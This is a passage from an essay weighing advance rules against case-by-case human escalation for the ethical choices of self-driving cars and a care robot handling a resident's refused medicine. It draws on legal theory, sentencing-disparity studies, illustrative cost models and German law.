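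Another complaint is that the scenarios have the wrong structure. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, borrows the legal scholar Barbara Fried's description of trolley problems. An individual faces a one-off decision, knows for certain what will follow almost at once, and doesn't need reasoning that extends to a larger number and variety of cases. A carmaker, by contrast, is a company choosing a program for millions of journeys with uncertain outcomes. Singh concludes that such quandaries offer little to research on responsible machines.

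The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that everyday situations, such as pedestrian crossings, raise the hard questions about self-driving cars, and that extreme situations distract from these questions. He also argues that a whole city or society has to agree on the answers. The transport researcher Noah Goodall made a similar case in 2016, when he proposed replacing trolley problems with risk management.

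A small calculation supports them. Suppose that a million cars each overtake ten cyclists a day, and that leaving half a metre less room raises the chance of killing the cyclist by one in a hundred million. Nobody could notice the difference on a single trip, but over a year the cars overtake cyclists 3.65 billion times, and about 36 more cyclists die. In return, traffic behind the cyclists is delayed slightly less. These figures are made up too, but every carmaker has to choose some gap, and its designers can certainly foresee this case.

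Kirchmair grants that self-driving cars will not constantly face trolley problems. But he argues that even the most extraordinary scenario becomes likelier when millions of cars drive an enormous number of kilometres, and that the law can regulate it in advance. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* reports Samuel Schwartz's calculation of how often such cases might occur. By some estimates, people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so if a trolley case came up only once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year.

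Schwartz's rate is an assumption, so the calculation shows only that rare cases can still happen. At that rate, one company's fleet driving 100 million miles a year would meet its first case after 120 years on average, and its engineers would be right to work on something else. A worldwide total of 1,000 is also small compared with the 1.35 million people who died on the world's roads in 2018, according to figures Kirchmair cites. But a parliament makes laws for every fleet on its roads and for decades, so it has more reason than a company to deal with rare cases.

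The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. Kirchmair thinks the difficult question is what probability of a collision is acceptable when a car starts a manoeuvre, and how to weigh that probability against the expected harm if every option carries some risk. This is the same question as the one about the cyclist, but with higher probabilities. Kirchmair would answer it by law because human drivers never had to answer it beforehand.

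Once people pass a driving test, others presume, rightly or wrongly, that they have the common sense to behave ethically in situations the test did not cover. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, argue that we probably should not presume this of automated vehicles, and consider how to test them for common sense. Unlike a law about trolley problems, such tests would help with unforeseen cases in general.

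### Which cases a regulator can foresee

The dispute is about how often dilemmas happen, which is separate from whether anyone can foresee them. The choice between five lives and one may be extremely rare, but philosophers have discussed versions of it for more than half a century. A common event can still have unexpected consequences. Before the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights but not for so many cars sending queries about them at once.

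Hart offers a better guide than frequency alone. He observes that lawmakers can foresee more in some fields than in others, and that they choose their techniques accordingly. They can forbid killing with a simple rule because killing "dominates" the other circumstances of a case. Few of those circumstances change anyone's view of it, and those that do, such as self-defence, are easy to list as exceptions. For careful behaviour in general, lawmakers can only require "reasonable care", because the precautions that make sense depend on too many things. Stopping, looking and listening at a junction causes almost no harm through delay, unless the car is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. In fields such as workplace safety, a legislature may set a vague aim and have a specialised agency write the rules for each industry.

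In a care home, hiding medicine in the food of a resident who has clearly refused it is probably a dominant feature of this kind, so a regulator can forbid it without foreseeing every situation in which it might happen. How often the robot should remind someone is more like reasonable care. The German rule that puts human life before property also depends on dominance, which is why it works quite well.

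A choice between lives is different because both options involve killing, so the objection to killing can't dominate. The decision then depends on other considerations, such as numbers, probabilities and who was already in danger, on which people agree much less. In Hart's account, lawmakers' aim is indeterminate because they did not anticipate the question and so have not settled it. But the German legislature anticipated the question of choosing between lives and still did not settle it. A policy can therefore be silent on a hard case even when its drafters foresaw it.

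Keeping records is the best way to improve foresight for ordinary cases. A kind of refusal that makes up 1 in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of being absent from the first 1,000 records, but only a 5% chance of being absent from the first 3,000. So a regulator who studies a few thousand refusals before writing her rule will know about nausea, dizziness and empty stomachs, and will probably have found some cases involving yellow pills as well.

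The regulator will also miss a great deal if there are many different rare kinds of refusal. Suppose there are 1,000 such kinds, each making up 1 in 10,000 refusals, so that together they account for a tenth of the total. After 3,000 records, each kind still has a 74% chance of never having come up, so about 7% of future refusals will be of a kind that the records don't contain. Writing a clause for each would waste the regulator's time, because no single kind matters much.

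A regulator can foresee common cases, cases with one dominant feature, and rare cases simple enough to describe in a sentence. She will have trouble foreseeing rare combinations of ordinary facts, and anything that changes after she writes the rule, such as the colour of a pill.

### When a rule is worth its cost

Even a regulator who could foresee most cases might decide against a rule, because writing one takes work. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares *rules*, whose content lawmakers set before anyone acts, with *standards*, whose content a court sets afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually take more work to create, since lawmakers have to decide the answers beforehand, but standards usually take more work to use, since each driver has to interpret them and each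 court has to apply them. Lawmakers only have to create a rule once, while the work of using a standard recurs in every case, so the argument for a rule is stronger the more often a kind of case arises.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can easily find out what that is. A driver under a legal standard has to guess what a court will later call reasonable, whereas a robot that escalates a case to the nurse gets its answer before it acts. But escalation takes up the nurse's time and delays the robot's action.

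Kaplow also separates how finely a command distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when someone supplies that detail, a point he restates in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule made in advance can be more detailed than a decision made on the spot, though people tend to confuse the two questions. A home therefore does not automatically get a more discerning decision by waiting for the nurse, or a blunter one by writing the answer down.

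### A cost model for the care robot

The following model applies Kaplow's argument to refused medicines. All figures are in euros and are invented only to show how the considerations interact.

Making the rule costs 500,000, which pays for research, consultation and programming. If there is no rule, the robot calls a nurse each time. Each call costs 25 in staff time and delay, and the nurse makes the wrong decision in 2% of cases. An error costs 1,000, so the average cost of an escalated case is

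25 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 45.

The rule needs no staff time. It gives the wrong answer in 1% of the cases its authors foresaw and in 20% of those they did not. An average foreseen case therefore costs 10 and an unforeseen one 200. If 10% of cases are unforeseen, the average is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29.

The rule saves 16 per case, so it pays for itself after 500,000 ÷ 16 = 31,250 cases. One robot with one refusal a week would take about 600 years to reach that number, while a regulator responsible for 1,000 such robots would reach it in a little over seven months. A national regulator might therefore commission such a rule, but a single care home should hardly ever commission one for itself.

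The result depends heavily on *u*, the share of unforeseen cases. The rule costs 10 + 190*u* per case, which reaches 45, the cost of calling the nurse, when *u* is about 18%. Above that level, the rule costs more per case than calling the nurse, however many robots follow it.

The rule does much better if the robot can recognise unforeseen cases and call the nurse only for those. If it recognises all of them, the average cost is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 45 = 13.50. If it recognises half, the cost is 45 for each unforeseen case it recognises and 200 for each one it misses, so the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 45 + 0.05 × 200 = 21.25.

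| Arrangement | Cost per case | Wrong decisions | Pays for itself after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse decides every case | 45.00 | 2.0% | No rule to pay for |
| Rule decides every case | 29.00 | 2.9% | 31,250 cases |
| Rule, with half of the unforeseen cases referred | 21.25 | 2.0% | about 21,100 cases |
| Rule, with all unforeseen cases referred | 13.50 | 1.1% | about 15,900 cases |

The column of wrong decisions matters when more is at stake. A rule that decides every case makes more mistakes than the nurse and is cheaper only because it saves her time. If an error costs more than about 2,800 instead of 1,000, the time saved no longer makes up for the extra mistakes, however many cases the rule decides. A rule with referrals makes no more mistakes than the nurse as long as the robot recognises at least half of the unforeseen cases, so it stays cheaper per case whatever an error costs. In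 this model, the ability to recognise exceptions is therefore worth more when mistakes are serious, but it is also the hardest part to build. The robot may notice a pill left on a saucer, but it has no obvious way to notice that a clear refusal rests on a misunderstanding about the colour.

A regulator would have trouble estimating *u*, since it is the number of things she hasn't thought of. Statisticians have a rough method, named after I.J. Good and Alan Turing, which estimates the share of future cases that will be of a new kind from the share of recorded cases that are the only ones of their kind. If 222 of 3,000 recorded refusals are unique, about 7% of future refusals should be of a new kind. This works only while the future resembles the records, and the regulator still has to decide which refusals count as the same kind.

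### What the model leaves out

The model assigns a cost of 1,000 to a wrong decision. Some of that might be the cost of a doctor's visit, but if the robot overrides a competent resident's refusal, or lets someone go without a medicine she wanted, it may be impossible to put a price on the wrong. Anyone who thinks so will not accept that saved staff time can compensate for it. They could still use the table to compare error rates, but they would have to separate the two kinds of error, because wrongly pressing a resident is a different wrong from wrongly leaving her alone.

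It also treats errors as independent. A nurse's mistakes are scattered, since she is tired one day and misreads a chart another, but a single rule produces the same mistake wherever the same facts recur. If the rule goes wrong for residents whose pills have changed colour, it does so in every home on the same morning, and a change of supplier could leave thousands of people without their heart medicine. The average cost per case would not show this. However, a repeated error is easier to detect than a scattered one, and one correction fixes it everywhere, so the harm depends largely on how soon somebody notices.

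The figure of 25 for a call applies only if a nurse is free, and the same change of supplier could overload the nurses, just as the power cut overloaded Waymo's agents.

Finally, values change, but the model assumes that a rule lasts for ever. If the regulator expects to rewrite the rule from scratch every five years, it has to justify the work of writing it within that time. For the rule without referrals, that requires at least 6,250 refusals a year. Some of the change in values will come from dealing with the cases themselves. On Hart's account, people decide what they want from a rule partly by meeting cases they had not imagined, so a regulator who has dealt with a few hundred yellow pills may want a different rule from her first.

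## Does a general rule or a decision on the single case judge better?

In the cost model for the care robot, the nurse had an error rate of 2%, and the rule had an error rate of 20% in cases its writers had not foreseen. Both figures are invented, and a busy nurse may not judge an unusual case better than a rule that a committee debated for months. Some philosophers think that moral judgement doesn't depend on general rules at all. The best data in favour of rules come from the American federal courts, which replaced much of their judges' discretion with rules in 1987 and restored a good deal of it in 2005.

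### Reasons that change sides

*Moral particularism* is the view that moral thought can do without general principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) traces it to Aristotle, who held that judgement about particular cases depends on perception. W.D. Ross took a more moderate position in 1930. He thought some kinds of conduct, such as acts of gratitude, are always a duty in some sense, but that a conflicting duty may matter more in the circumstances. He did not think it useful to look for principles without exceptions about what to do overall.

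Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, goes further than Ross and denies that a fact must count the same way each time it occurs. As PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* quotes him, a reason in one case may be "a reason on the other side" in another. Humour is usually a reason to make a remark, but if the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all, or even a reason to keep quiet. Other facts can strengthen a reason, as when a joke would lift a needlessly gloomy mood.

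In the same way, Mrs Brandt's two refusals count in favour of leaving her alone on the morning when the new dose makes her dizzy, but are a reason to go back to her on the morning when she mistakes the yellow pill for somebody else's.

This causes trouble for any program that adds up fixed weights, as the voting system built on the Moral Machine data does. Suppose a program scores remarks, with 2 points for being funny and −3 for being offensive. A remark that is both gets −1, so the program ranks it above one that is merely offensive. If the joke actually makes the insult worse, the right score might be −4, and no pair of weights can produce 2, −3 and −4 together. The program needs a third number, which it adds only when both features are present:

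2 − 3 − 3 = −4.

Once the program has that number, though, it gets all three remarks right. Generalists answer Dancy in roughly this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that reasons can depend on context in a way that somebody could still write down. Kant, for example, arguably thought that making a person happy counts in favour of an act when it is compatible with the moral law, and otherwise doesn't count at all. This is a principle, even though it makes the reason depend on context. Dancy replies that if reasons work as he says, any principles that fit them would be "cosmic accidents".

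A regulator doesn't need to settle whether such principles exist, because she is only looking for principles that are good to follow. The encyclopedia distinguishes these from principles that explain why an act is right. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice. The regulator should worry about the number of exceptions. It may be possible in principle to write them all down, but nobody will, because there are too many. The Moral Machine voting system uses 23 features, which form 253 pairs, and any pair might need its own correction. Even if every feature were a plain yes or no, there would be more than eight million combinations, and the system had only about 14 answers from each voter.

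Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that making an animal suffer always seems to count against an act. He also objects that Dancy's examples aren't about ultimate reasons. Funniness, for instance, may matter only because people enjoy it. If he is right, rules are safest when they refer to things like suffering and death. They are riskiest when they refer to outward signs such as the number of refusals, even though a robot can count refusals much more easily than it can detect suffering.

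People most want a car to act on the number of lives at stake, but how that number affects the verdict also depends on the other facts of the case. Kirchmair shows this with the original trolley problem. In Philippa Foot's case from 1967, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only from one track to another, with five men on the first and one on the second, and Foot thinks he may steer towards the one. Judith Jarvis Thomson found that most people would let a bystander at the switch do the same. But they wouldn't let anyone push a fat man off a bridge to stop the trolley, although this too would kill one person and save five. Foot and Thomson took these verdicts for granted, and the "problem" was to explain the difference. A particularist could say that saving five no longer counts as a reason on the bridge, while a generalist would say that it still counts but the man's rights outweigh it.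 On either account it is wrong to push him, but a program that only counted lives would do so.

Particularists often compare good moral judgement to seeing. An experienced nurse looks at a resident and sees that something is wrong before she can say what. Generalists answer that such judgements may still follow rules, since people can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, and grammar has rules. The comparison is still useful here because it makes judgement depend on practice. Mrs Brandt's nurse has dealt with hundreds of refused pills, while a remote assistant who mostly answers routine questions about things like traffic cones, and gets one real moral conflict a year, has had little chance to learn this kind of judgement.

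### Excusing a driver and programming a car

The German Ethics Commission gave a legal argument for deciding case by case. In its Rule 8, it holds that no one can program a response to a genuine dilemma that is beyond ethical question. It relies on the distinction in criminal law between an unlawful act and a culpable person. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully, but a court that considers the special circumstances afterwards may find that she is not culpable. The commission concludes that nobody can readily turn such verdicts into general judgements made in advance, or into programs.

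Kirchmair translates two classic examples used by German lawyers. In Josef Kohler's case of 1915, a driver who can't stop will kill somebody whichever way he steers. Kohler asked whether a court could punish him for the death he caused, and answered "certainly not". In Hans Welzel's case of 1951, a freight car breaks loose and races down a steep mountain track towards a passenger train standing in a station. At the last minute, a railway official diverts the freight car into a siding, knowing it will kill three workers there. Welzel argued that the official was not culpable.

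Both men wanted to know whether to punish somebody. Kirchmair rightly objects that this is a different question from what a legislature should require of every car before anything has happened. A court that acquits the official hasn't decided that he ought to have switched the points. Welzel did think he ought to have switched them, but on ethical grounds that the acquittal doesn't depend on.

Court verdicts on human drivers don't rule out giving cars instructions in advance, although Rule 8 comes close to reading them that way. Courts excuse people partly because they were frightened and had no time. A car's designers can't claim that excuse, so they need a justification for the rule they wrote, and they may have one. In Kohler's case, if a court would acquit the driver whichever way he steered, even a hundred such acquittals would give an engineer no pattern to copy. But a rule that tells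 every car to brake hard and stay in its lane would be consistent with all of them.

The commission's own report contains a better way to judge such a rule, in its comparison of collision-avoidance systems to airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything it reasonably could to reduce such risks. Here the commission does judge a machine by decisions that people made beforehand, without needing the details of any one crash.

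Rule 8 also rests on too favorable a view of human drivers. According to the rule, no program can replace "a responsible driver with the moral capacity to make correct judgements". Some drivers have that capacity most of the time, but few can use it in the second before a crash. The people involved may behave unpredictably, as the rule mentions, but this makes the decision as hard for the driver as for a program.

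The commission also worried about self-determination. Even if the programmer chooses correctly, people would no longer govern themselves when their lives are at stake, because somebody else has made the choice. This is a serious objection in the commission's example of the hillside road, where a driver might choose to go over the cliff to spare the children. But it doesn't apply to the children, since someone else decides for them whether that is the driver or the programmer. It doesn't support escalation to a stranger in a control room either. The commission applies the same idea to care robots, which may lay out a patient's medicine but would take away his right to decide if they forced him to swallow it. On this argument, Mrs Brandt is the person to ask, and a rule that accepts her second refusal respects her self-determination more than a nurse who overrules her.

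### What a rule protects people from

Suppose Mr Keller, in the next room, takes the same medicine as Mrs Brandt and refuses it on the same morning because it makes him dizzy. Mrs Brandt's nurse lets her skip the dose, but his nurse tells the robot to insist. Neither nurse has obviously made a mistake, but Mr Keller can fairly ask why his refusal counted for less. The regulator's rule would have treated both patients alike, and Mr Keller could have looked up beforehand what the robot would do.

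Dancy doesn't think people need principles to be predictable. A review of his book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates his reply with two characters. Gerry is predictable because he accepts a set of moral principles, and Patty because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. That seems fair for most of daily life. But I can predict Patty only if I can work out the right answer myself, and in a dilemma people disagree about what that is, though they could still predict Gerry from his principles.

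A rule is also written before anyone knows whom it will hurt. The engineer who programs a car can't favour a neighbour or someone who looks respectable, because she doesn't know who will be standing at the side of the road. A remote assistant watching live video can see that one pedestrian is a child and another is drunk. German law forbids a car's program to weigh such features, but the same ban would be hard to enforce on an assistant's judgement. The Moral Machine's users favoured high-status characters in particular accidents but mostly not on the sliders, which gives some reason for concern. Those characters were only drawings, so this is weak evidence about real victims.

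Escalation is useful because it lets a person look at the individual, as the nurse can look at Mrs Brandt. Whether this helps more than it harms depends on how people use their discretion, and court records offer evidence of that.

### American judges before and after the guidelines

Until 1987, an American federal judge could choose almost any sentence within wide limits set by statute. Marvin Frankel, a judge himself, thought this intolerable and helped organise an experiment in the early 1970s. The organisers sent identical case reports to 50 judges and asked for a sentence in each case. In one case, the harshest judge gave 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient gave 3 years. Sentences varied throughout the range, so the disagreement was not caused by just a few eccentric judges.

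Congress responded by creating a commission, which wrote binding guidelines consisting mainly of a grid with 258 boxes. One side of the grid measures the seriousness of the crime, and the other measures the offender's criminal record. The box where they meet gives a range of sentences, with the maximum about 25% above the minimum. Judges could depart from the range only in limited circumstances.

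Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, tested whether this made judges' sentences more alike. They define *disparity* as how much sentences would vary if every possible decision-maker handled the same offender. Nobody can run that experiment on real offenders, but many courts assign cases to judges at random. Over enough cases, each judge in such a court gets about the same mix of cases, so differences between their average sentences must come from the judges.

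In 1986–87, the expected difference between two judges in the same courthouse was about 17% of the average sentence of 29 months, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, it was about 11% of an average of 35 months, or 3.9 months. The rules therefore seem to have reduced the difference by about a third as a share of the average sentence, but only by about a fifth in months, because sentences had become longer overall.

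The guidelines may not be the only cause of the improvement. Congress introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. They also measured the sentences judges announced, not the time people served. Before 1987, parole boards with their own guidelines may already have evened out some of the differences in time served.

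In 2005 the Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines could only be advisory, and two decisions in 2007 gave judges still more freedom. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that the differences between judges had doubled. An earlier draft, Yang (2013), used a different sample and reports the differences in months. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.6 months longer than the average judge did. After the 2007 decisions, the difference was 5.3 months. These figures can't be compared with those of Anderson and colleagues, who used a different measure. Judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never worked under binding guidelines, seemed less attached to them.

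The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) covers judges in 30 cities from 2005 to 2017. Law360 reports that differences between judges' sentences within a city grew in most of the cities but shrank in Oklahoma City.

Still, discretion and disparity rose and fell together over three decades, which is fairly good evidence that binding rules make decisions more alike. It is harder to say how much this matters. In one study that Yang cites, the identity of the judge explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences before the guidelines and 1.24% afterwards. These shares are small because crimes differ so much, but Anderson and colleagues point out that a small share can still mean a large difference for the person sentenced. The averages also hide disagreement. A judge who is hard on drugs and soft on fraud may have the same average as a colleague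 with the opposite views, though they would disagree about almost every defendant.

### Alike, but fair?

None of these figures measures whether the sentences were right. If every judge gave every defendant ten years, disparity would be zero. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the guidelines may have created "unwarranted uniformity", which they did not measure. Critics complained, for example, that the guidelines stopped judges from taking into account that a white-collar offender had already lost his reputation and future earnings. A rule can also be unjust and still be applied consistently. Federal law punished crack cocaine differently from the same amount of powdered cocaine. Whether or not that distinction was just, it doesn't count as disparity, because it doesn't depend on the judge.

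People who worked with the guidelines were often unhappy with them. In 1987, as a senior Justice Department official, Stephen Trott urged the commission to leave judges little discretion. By 1994 he was a judge, and wrote that "the cure is worse than the disease". Kate Stith, one of the three researchers behind the 1999 study, and Amy Baron-Evans later argued that *Booker* had improved federal sentencing. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges said the advisory guidelines served the purposes of sentencing best, and 3% preferred the mandatory ones. The survey isn't decisive, because judges have an interest in their own discretion, but they also saw the cases that the grid handled badly.

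One might expect a binding rule at least to protect minorities from prejudiced judges. The evidence on this is surprisingly mixed.

- Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, found that Black defendants received 2 months more than comparable white defendants after *Booker*, and that the gap was greater among newly appointed judges.
- Starr and a co-author followed cases from arrest to sentence and found no evidence that racial disparity had grown since *Booker*.
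- Fischman and Schanzenbach, in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, concluded that judges' discretion probably *reduces* racial disparity, and argued that earlier studies had not dealt directly with the effect of mandatory minimums.
- Cohen and Yang (2016) found that judges with different party affiliations differ in how they treat Black and white defendants, and that these differences grow when judges have more discretion.

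The disagreement is partly about which stage of the process to examine. A mandatory minimum binds the judge, but a prosecutor decides whether to charge an offence that carries one. Yang found that prosecutors seemed to bring such charges depending on which judge had the case, and that after *Booker* they brought them more often against Black defendants. So a strict rule for one official can move the discretion to another, whose choices are less visible.

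Something similar could happen in the care home. Under the regulator's rule, the robot accepts a refusal only from a resident whose file lists her as able to decide, so whoever fills in that line has a good deal of power over whether a refusal counts. A nurse who thinks Mrs Brandt should take her pills can no longer tell the robot to insist, but could still ask for a new assessment of Mrs Brandt's mental capacity.

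Courts are an imperfect model for how people respond when a robot asks for help. A sentencing judge has reports, two lawyers and the defendant in the room, and can take her time. If judges' sentences still differ by months under these conditions, nurses who read a robot's message between seeing patients will probably not agree more. But people disagree deeply about the purpose of punishment, and they may disagree less about decisions involving heart pills.

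### When the person on call knows more than the rule

Let the decision be how long the robot should wait before it offers a refused pill again. The right wait differs between residents and mornings, and three quantities determine whether a nurse or a rule gets closer to it on average. *S* is the variation due to facts that the nurse can see and the rule ignores. *U* is the variation due to facts that neither takes into account. *N* is the nurses' own scatter, meaning how much their answers to the same case differ. If the rule prescribes the right average wait and the nurses are also right on average, the mean squared errors are

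rule: *S* + *U*

nurse: *U* + *N*

The nurse does better only if *S* is larger than *N*, that is, if what she can see matters more than her own inconsistency.

Here are some invented figures. Facts in the resident's chart shift the right wait by a standard deviation of 20 minutes, so *S* is 400. Facts that nobody knows shift it by 10 minutes, so *U* is 100. The nurses' answers scatter by 15 minutes, so *N* is 225. The rule's mean squared error is 500, a typical error of about 22 minutes, and the nurse's is 325, or 18 minutes. If the robot sends the nurse only a line of text and she can't open the chart, *S* falls to 100 and *U* rises to 400. The rule's error stays the same, but the nurse's mean squared error rises to 625, or 25 minutes, which makes her worse than the rule even though her skill hasn't changed.

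A person consulted remotely sees the data the system sends, all of which the system already had. If the decisive fact is a number, such as last week's increase in the dose, the regulator can include it in the rule, which makes the nurse's advantage smaller. Calling her is worthwhile only if she interprets the same data better than the robot does or has information it lacks.

People do interpret some data better, though less reliably than one would hope. The Waymo agent in Austin was looking at a school bus, which most adults can recognise, and still gave the wrong answer about its signals. An independent source of information is a stronger reason to expect a person to judge better. Mrs Brandt's nurse had the chart, but she changed her mind because Mrs Brandt told her about the dizziness. A robot that can hold a conversation could ask too, but its rule would then need an instruction for every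 answer a resident might give, which brings back the problem of the eight million combinations.

Remote assistants for cars are in a much weaker position when the question is a moral one. They can't talk to the pedestrians, have never met them, and see them only through the car's own cameras. At a glance, they can add only the pedestrians' age, sex and apparent status, which German law doesn't allow to count. Even with a minute to think, an assistant would probably know nothing about a choice between hitting five people and hitting one that policymakers didn't. She would bring her own view on whether one life may be sacrificed to save several, and the next assistant might have a different one.

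A care home can test whether its nurses are worth calling. It could copy Frankel's experiment and give ten nurses the same thirty recorded refusals, each with the exact message the robot would send. The spread of the ten answers to a single refusal gives a rough estimate of *N*. Averaging the ten answers to each refusal removes most of that scatter, so the spread of the thirty averages gives a rough estimate of *S*. If *N* is larger than *S*, a resident's treatment depends more on which nurse is on duty than on her reasons for refusing. The home could then improve the message by adding the resident's chart and a button to speak to her, and repeat the test before it gives up on calling the nurse.

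## Who is entitled to decide?

Being good at making a decision does not entitle someone to make it. A nurse may judge what to do about refused pills better than any rule could and still have no right to overrule Mrs Brandt. Neither does a cardiologist visiting the room next door, even if he knows more about hearts than anyone else in the building. If a car kills a pedestrian, her family will want to know who gave the carmaker the right to choose, as well as whether the car's program was sensible.

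In *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020), Himmelreich argues that the debate on self-driving cars has neglected the question of who is entitled to decide. He says writers either deduce answers from a moral theory or look for them in social science, and that neither is enough because people have to make these decisions together. Someone can be sure that a car should save five people rather than one and still wonder whether she may force this on neighbours who disagree. A survey doesn't settle that, because most people may endorse a policy without being entitled to impose it on the rest.

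He adds three concerns from political philosophy. Reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morals, they have an interest in running their own lives, and binding decisions need legitimate authority, which he thinks carmakers lack.

### Five sources of legitimacy

A decision can draw its legitimacy from several sources:

- Authorisation by voters: citizens elected the people who decide, or elected those who appointed them, and the deciders stay within their powers.
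- Public reasons: the deciders explain themselves in terms that people with different religions and moral views could accept.
- Equal treatment: everyone's life counts the same, and like cases get like answers.
- A chance to contest: someone who objects can take the decision to a person or court with the power to change it.
- Consent: the people who bear the risk have agreed to it.

Not every decision needs all five. For example, a surgeon needs her patient's consent but not a vote, and a parliament can tax people without their individual consent.

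| Who decides | Authorisation | Public reasons | Equal treatment | Chance to contest | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, by statute | Direct | Debates and an official explanation | One rule for all, though it may favour some | In court, even before anyone is hurt | Only through the vote |
| A commission | Indirect, and only to advise | Usually a published report | One recommendation for all | Parliament can ignore it | None |
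| The public, by survey | None | Answers without reasons | Every answer counts alike, but perhaps not every victim | None | Only to being asked |
| A company, by its own rule | At most a permit | Whatever it publishes | Within its own fleet | Protest, or a lawsuit after the harm | From customers, not pedestrians |
| A remote employee | None of her own | Perhaps a line in a log | Depends on who answers | Only afterwards | Possible if she can talk to the person |

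A statute has the strongest claim to legitimacy, though children and foreign visitors use the roads without having a vote. Its authority covers only what it decides. The German act doesn't address the choice between five lives and one, so a carmaker that makes this choice can't claim that parliament made it.

The German Ethics Commission gave strong reasons for its rules and published its members' disagreements. But a minister had appointed it to give advice, and its rules became binding only where parliament or the ministry adopted them. A survey like the Moral Machine has less authority still, because its respondents would have had no mandate to answer on anyone else's behalf even if they had been a perfect sample of the public.

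Von Hugo's promise to put Mercedes owners first would have had the consent only of those owners. The public contested the decision, and its anger made the company withdraw the promise. But the promise came to light because a journalist asked the right question at a motor show, and pedestrians can't count on that happening.

Remote assistants are employees who hold no public office. A parliament can give them some authority, as Germany's did for the technical supervisor, who may approve crossing a solid line, but this falls far short of a power to choose between lives. The nurse is better placed because she can ask Mrs Brandt, who is clear-headed and is risking only her own heart. If Mrs Brandt refuses the pill, her refusal should outweigh everything else in the table, and no majority could entitle the nurse to force it on her.

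### Consent before anyone knows who the victims are

During a crash, a car can't get anyone's consent, and nobody would agree to be the person it hits. But before anyone knows who the victims will be, people might agree to a rule that makes them safer overall, even though it could one day kill them. The Ethics Commission considered this argument for programming cars to minimise the number of victims, and Kirchmair defends a version of it.

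The obvious weakness is the claim that every road user gains, because a swerving car may raise the risk of someone like the postman, who usually walks alone. Here are some invented figures for deaths per million people a year:

| | Postmen | Other pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 40 | 30 |
| Self-driving cars that stay on course | 12 | 10 |
| Self-driving cars that swerve | 13 | 8 |

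The swerving cars are much safer for everyone than cars driven by humans, and a carmaker would probably advertise them that way. But postmen owe this gain to self-driving cars in general and would be slightly safer still without the swerve, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows.

A regulator could try to offset this. If cars also slowed down near people walking alone, and this cut the postmen's risk to 11, the two rules together would leave everyone safer than if cars stayed on course. She would first have to find out who the postmen are, which takes accident data as well as philosophical argument.

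Alternatively, we can imagine that the postman doesn't know he is a postman. This is Rawls's veil of ignorance, to which Kirchmair appeals. If people behind the veil want the best average chance, they will choose the swerve as long as other pedestrians far outnumber postmen. But Rawls thought that people choosing the basic principles of their society behind the veil would look first at the worst position. If they reasoned the same way about the car, they would tell it to stay on course, because on the figures above the risk in the worst position is 12 deaths per million without the swerve and 13 with it. What people would choose behind the veil therefore depends on how we assume they deal with risk.

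The other weakness is that nobody has actually consented. If asked at forty, Mrs Brandt might well have agreed that a nurse should insist that she take her heart pills when she was old. That would not entitle the nurse to force her to swallow them today. What someone would have agreed to in different circumstances may be a reason to treat her in a certain way, but it does not give anyone permission to do so.

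Defenders of the argument from ignorance can reply that states routinely impose risks without individual consent. A speed limit of 50 km/h instead of 30 will kill some people who never agreed to it. That is true, but the limit is legitimate because an elected authority set it and can give reasons for it. The argument from ignorance is best understood as one such reason, and a fairly good one where risks are nearly equal, but someone with the authority to decide still has to make the decision.

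### A minister and a hijacked plane

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft and circled over Frankfurt's banking district, threatening to crash it into the European Central Bank. The police evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He later landed and let the police arrest him.

This incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Germany to pass the Aviation Security Act of January 2005, whose section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), the air force first had to monitor the plane, warn it and try to redirect it. It could then force the plane off course, order it to land or fire warning shots. If none of this could prevent the disaster, and the circumstances showed that somebody meant to use the plane to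 kill people, the defence minister or a deputy from the cabinet could order the air force to shoot it down.

This was runtime escalation that parliament had authorised in advance. The statute specified what would trigger escalation, what steps had to come before it and whom to call, and it left the decision in each case to that person.

A published rule has the advantage that people can challenge it before anyone uses it, while they can usually contest a decision made on the spot only when it is too late. *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), a press release from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, describes a challenge to a law that had not yet been used. The six complainants, four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain, flew often, and the judges held that nobody could reasonably expect them to wait until they became victims.

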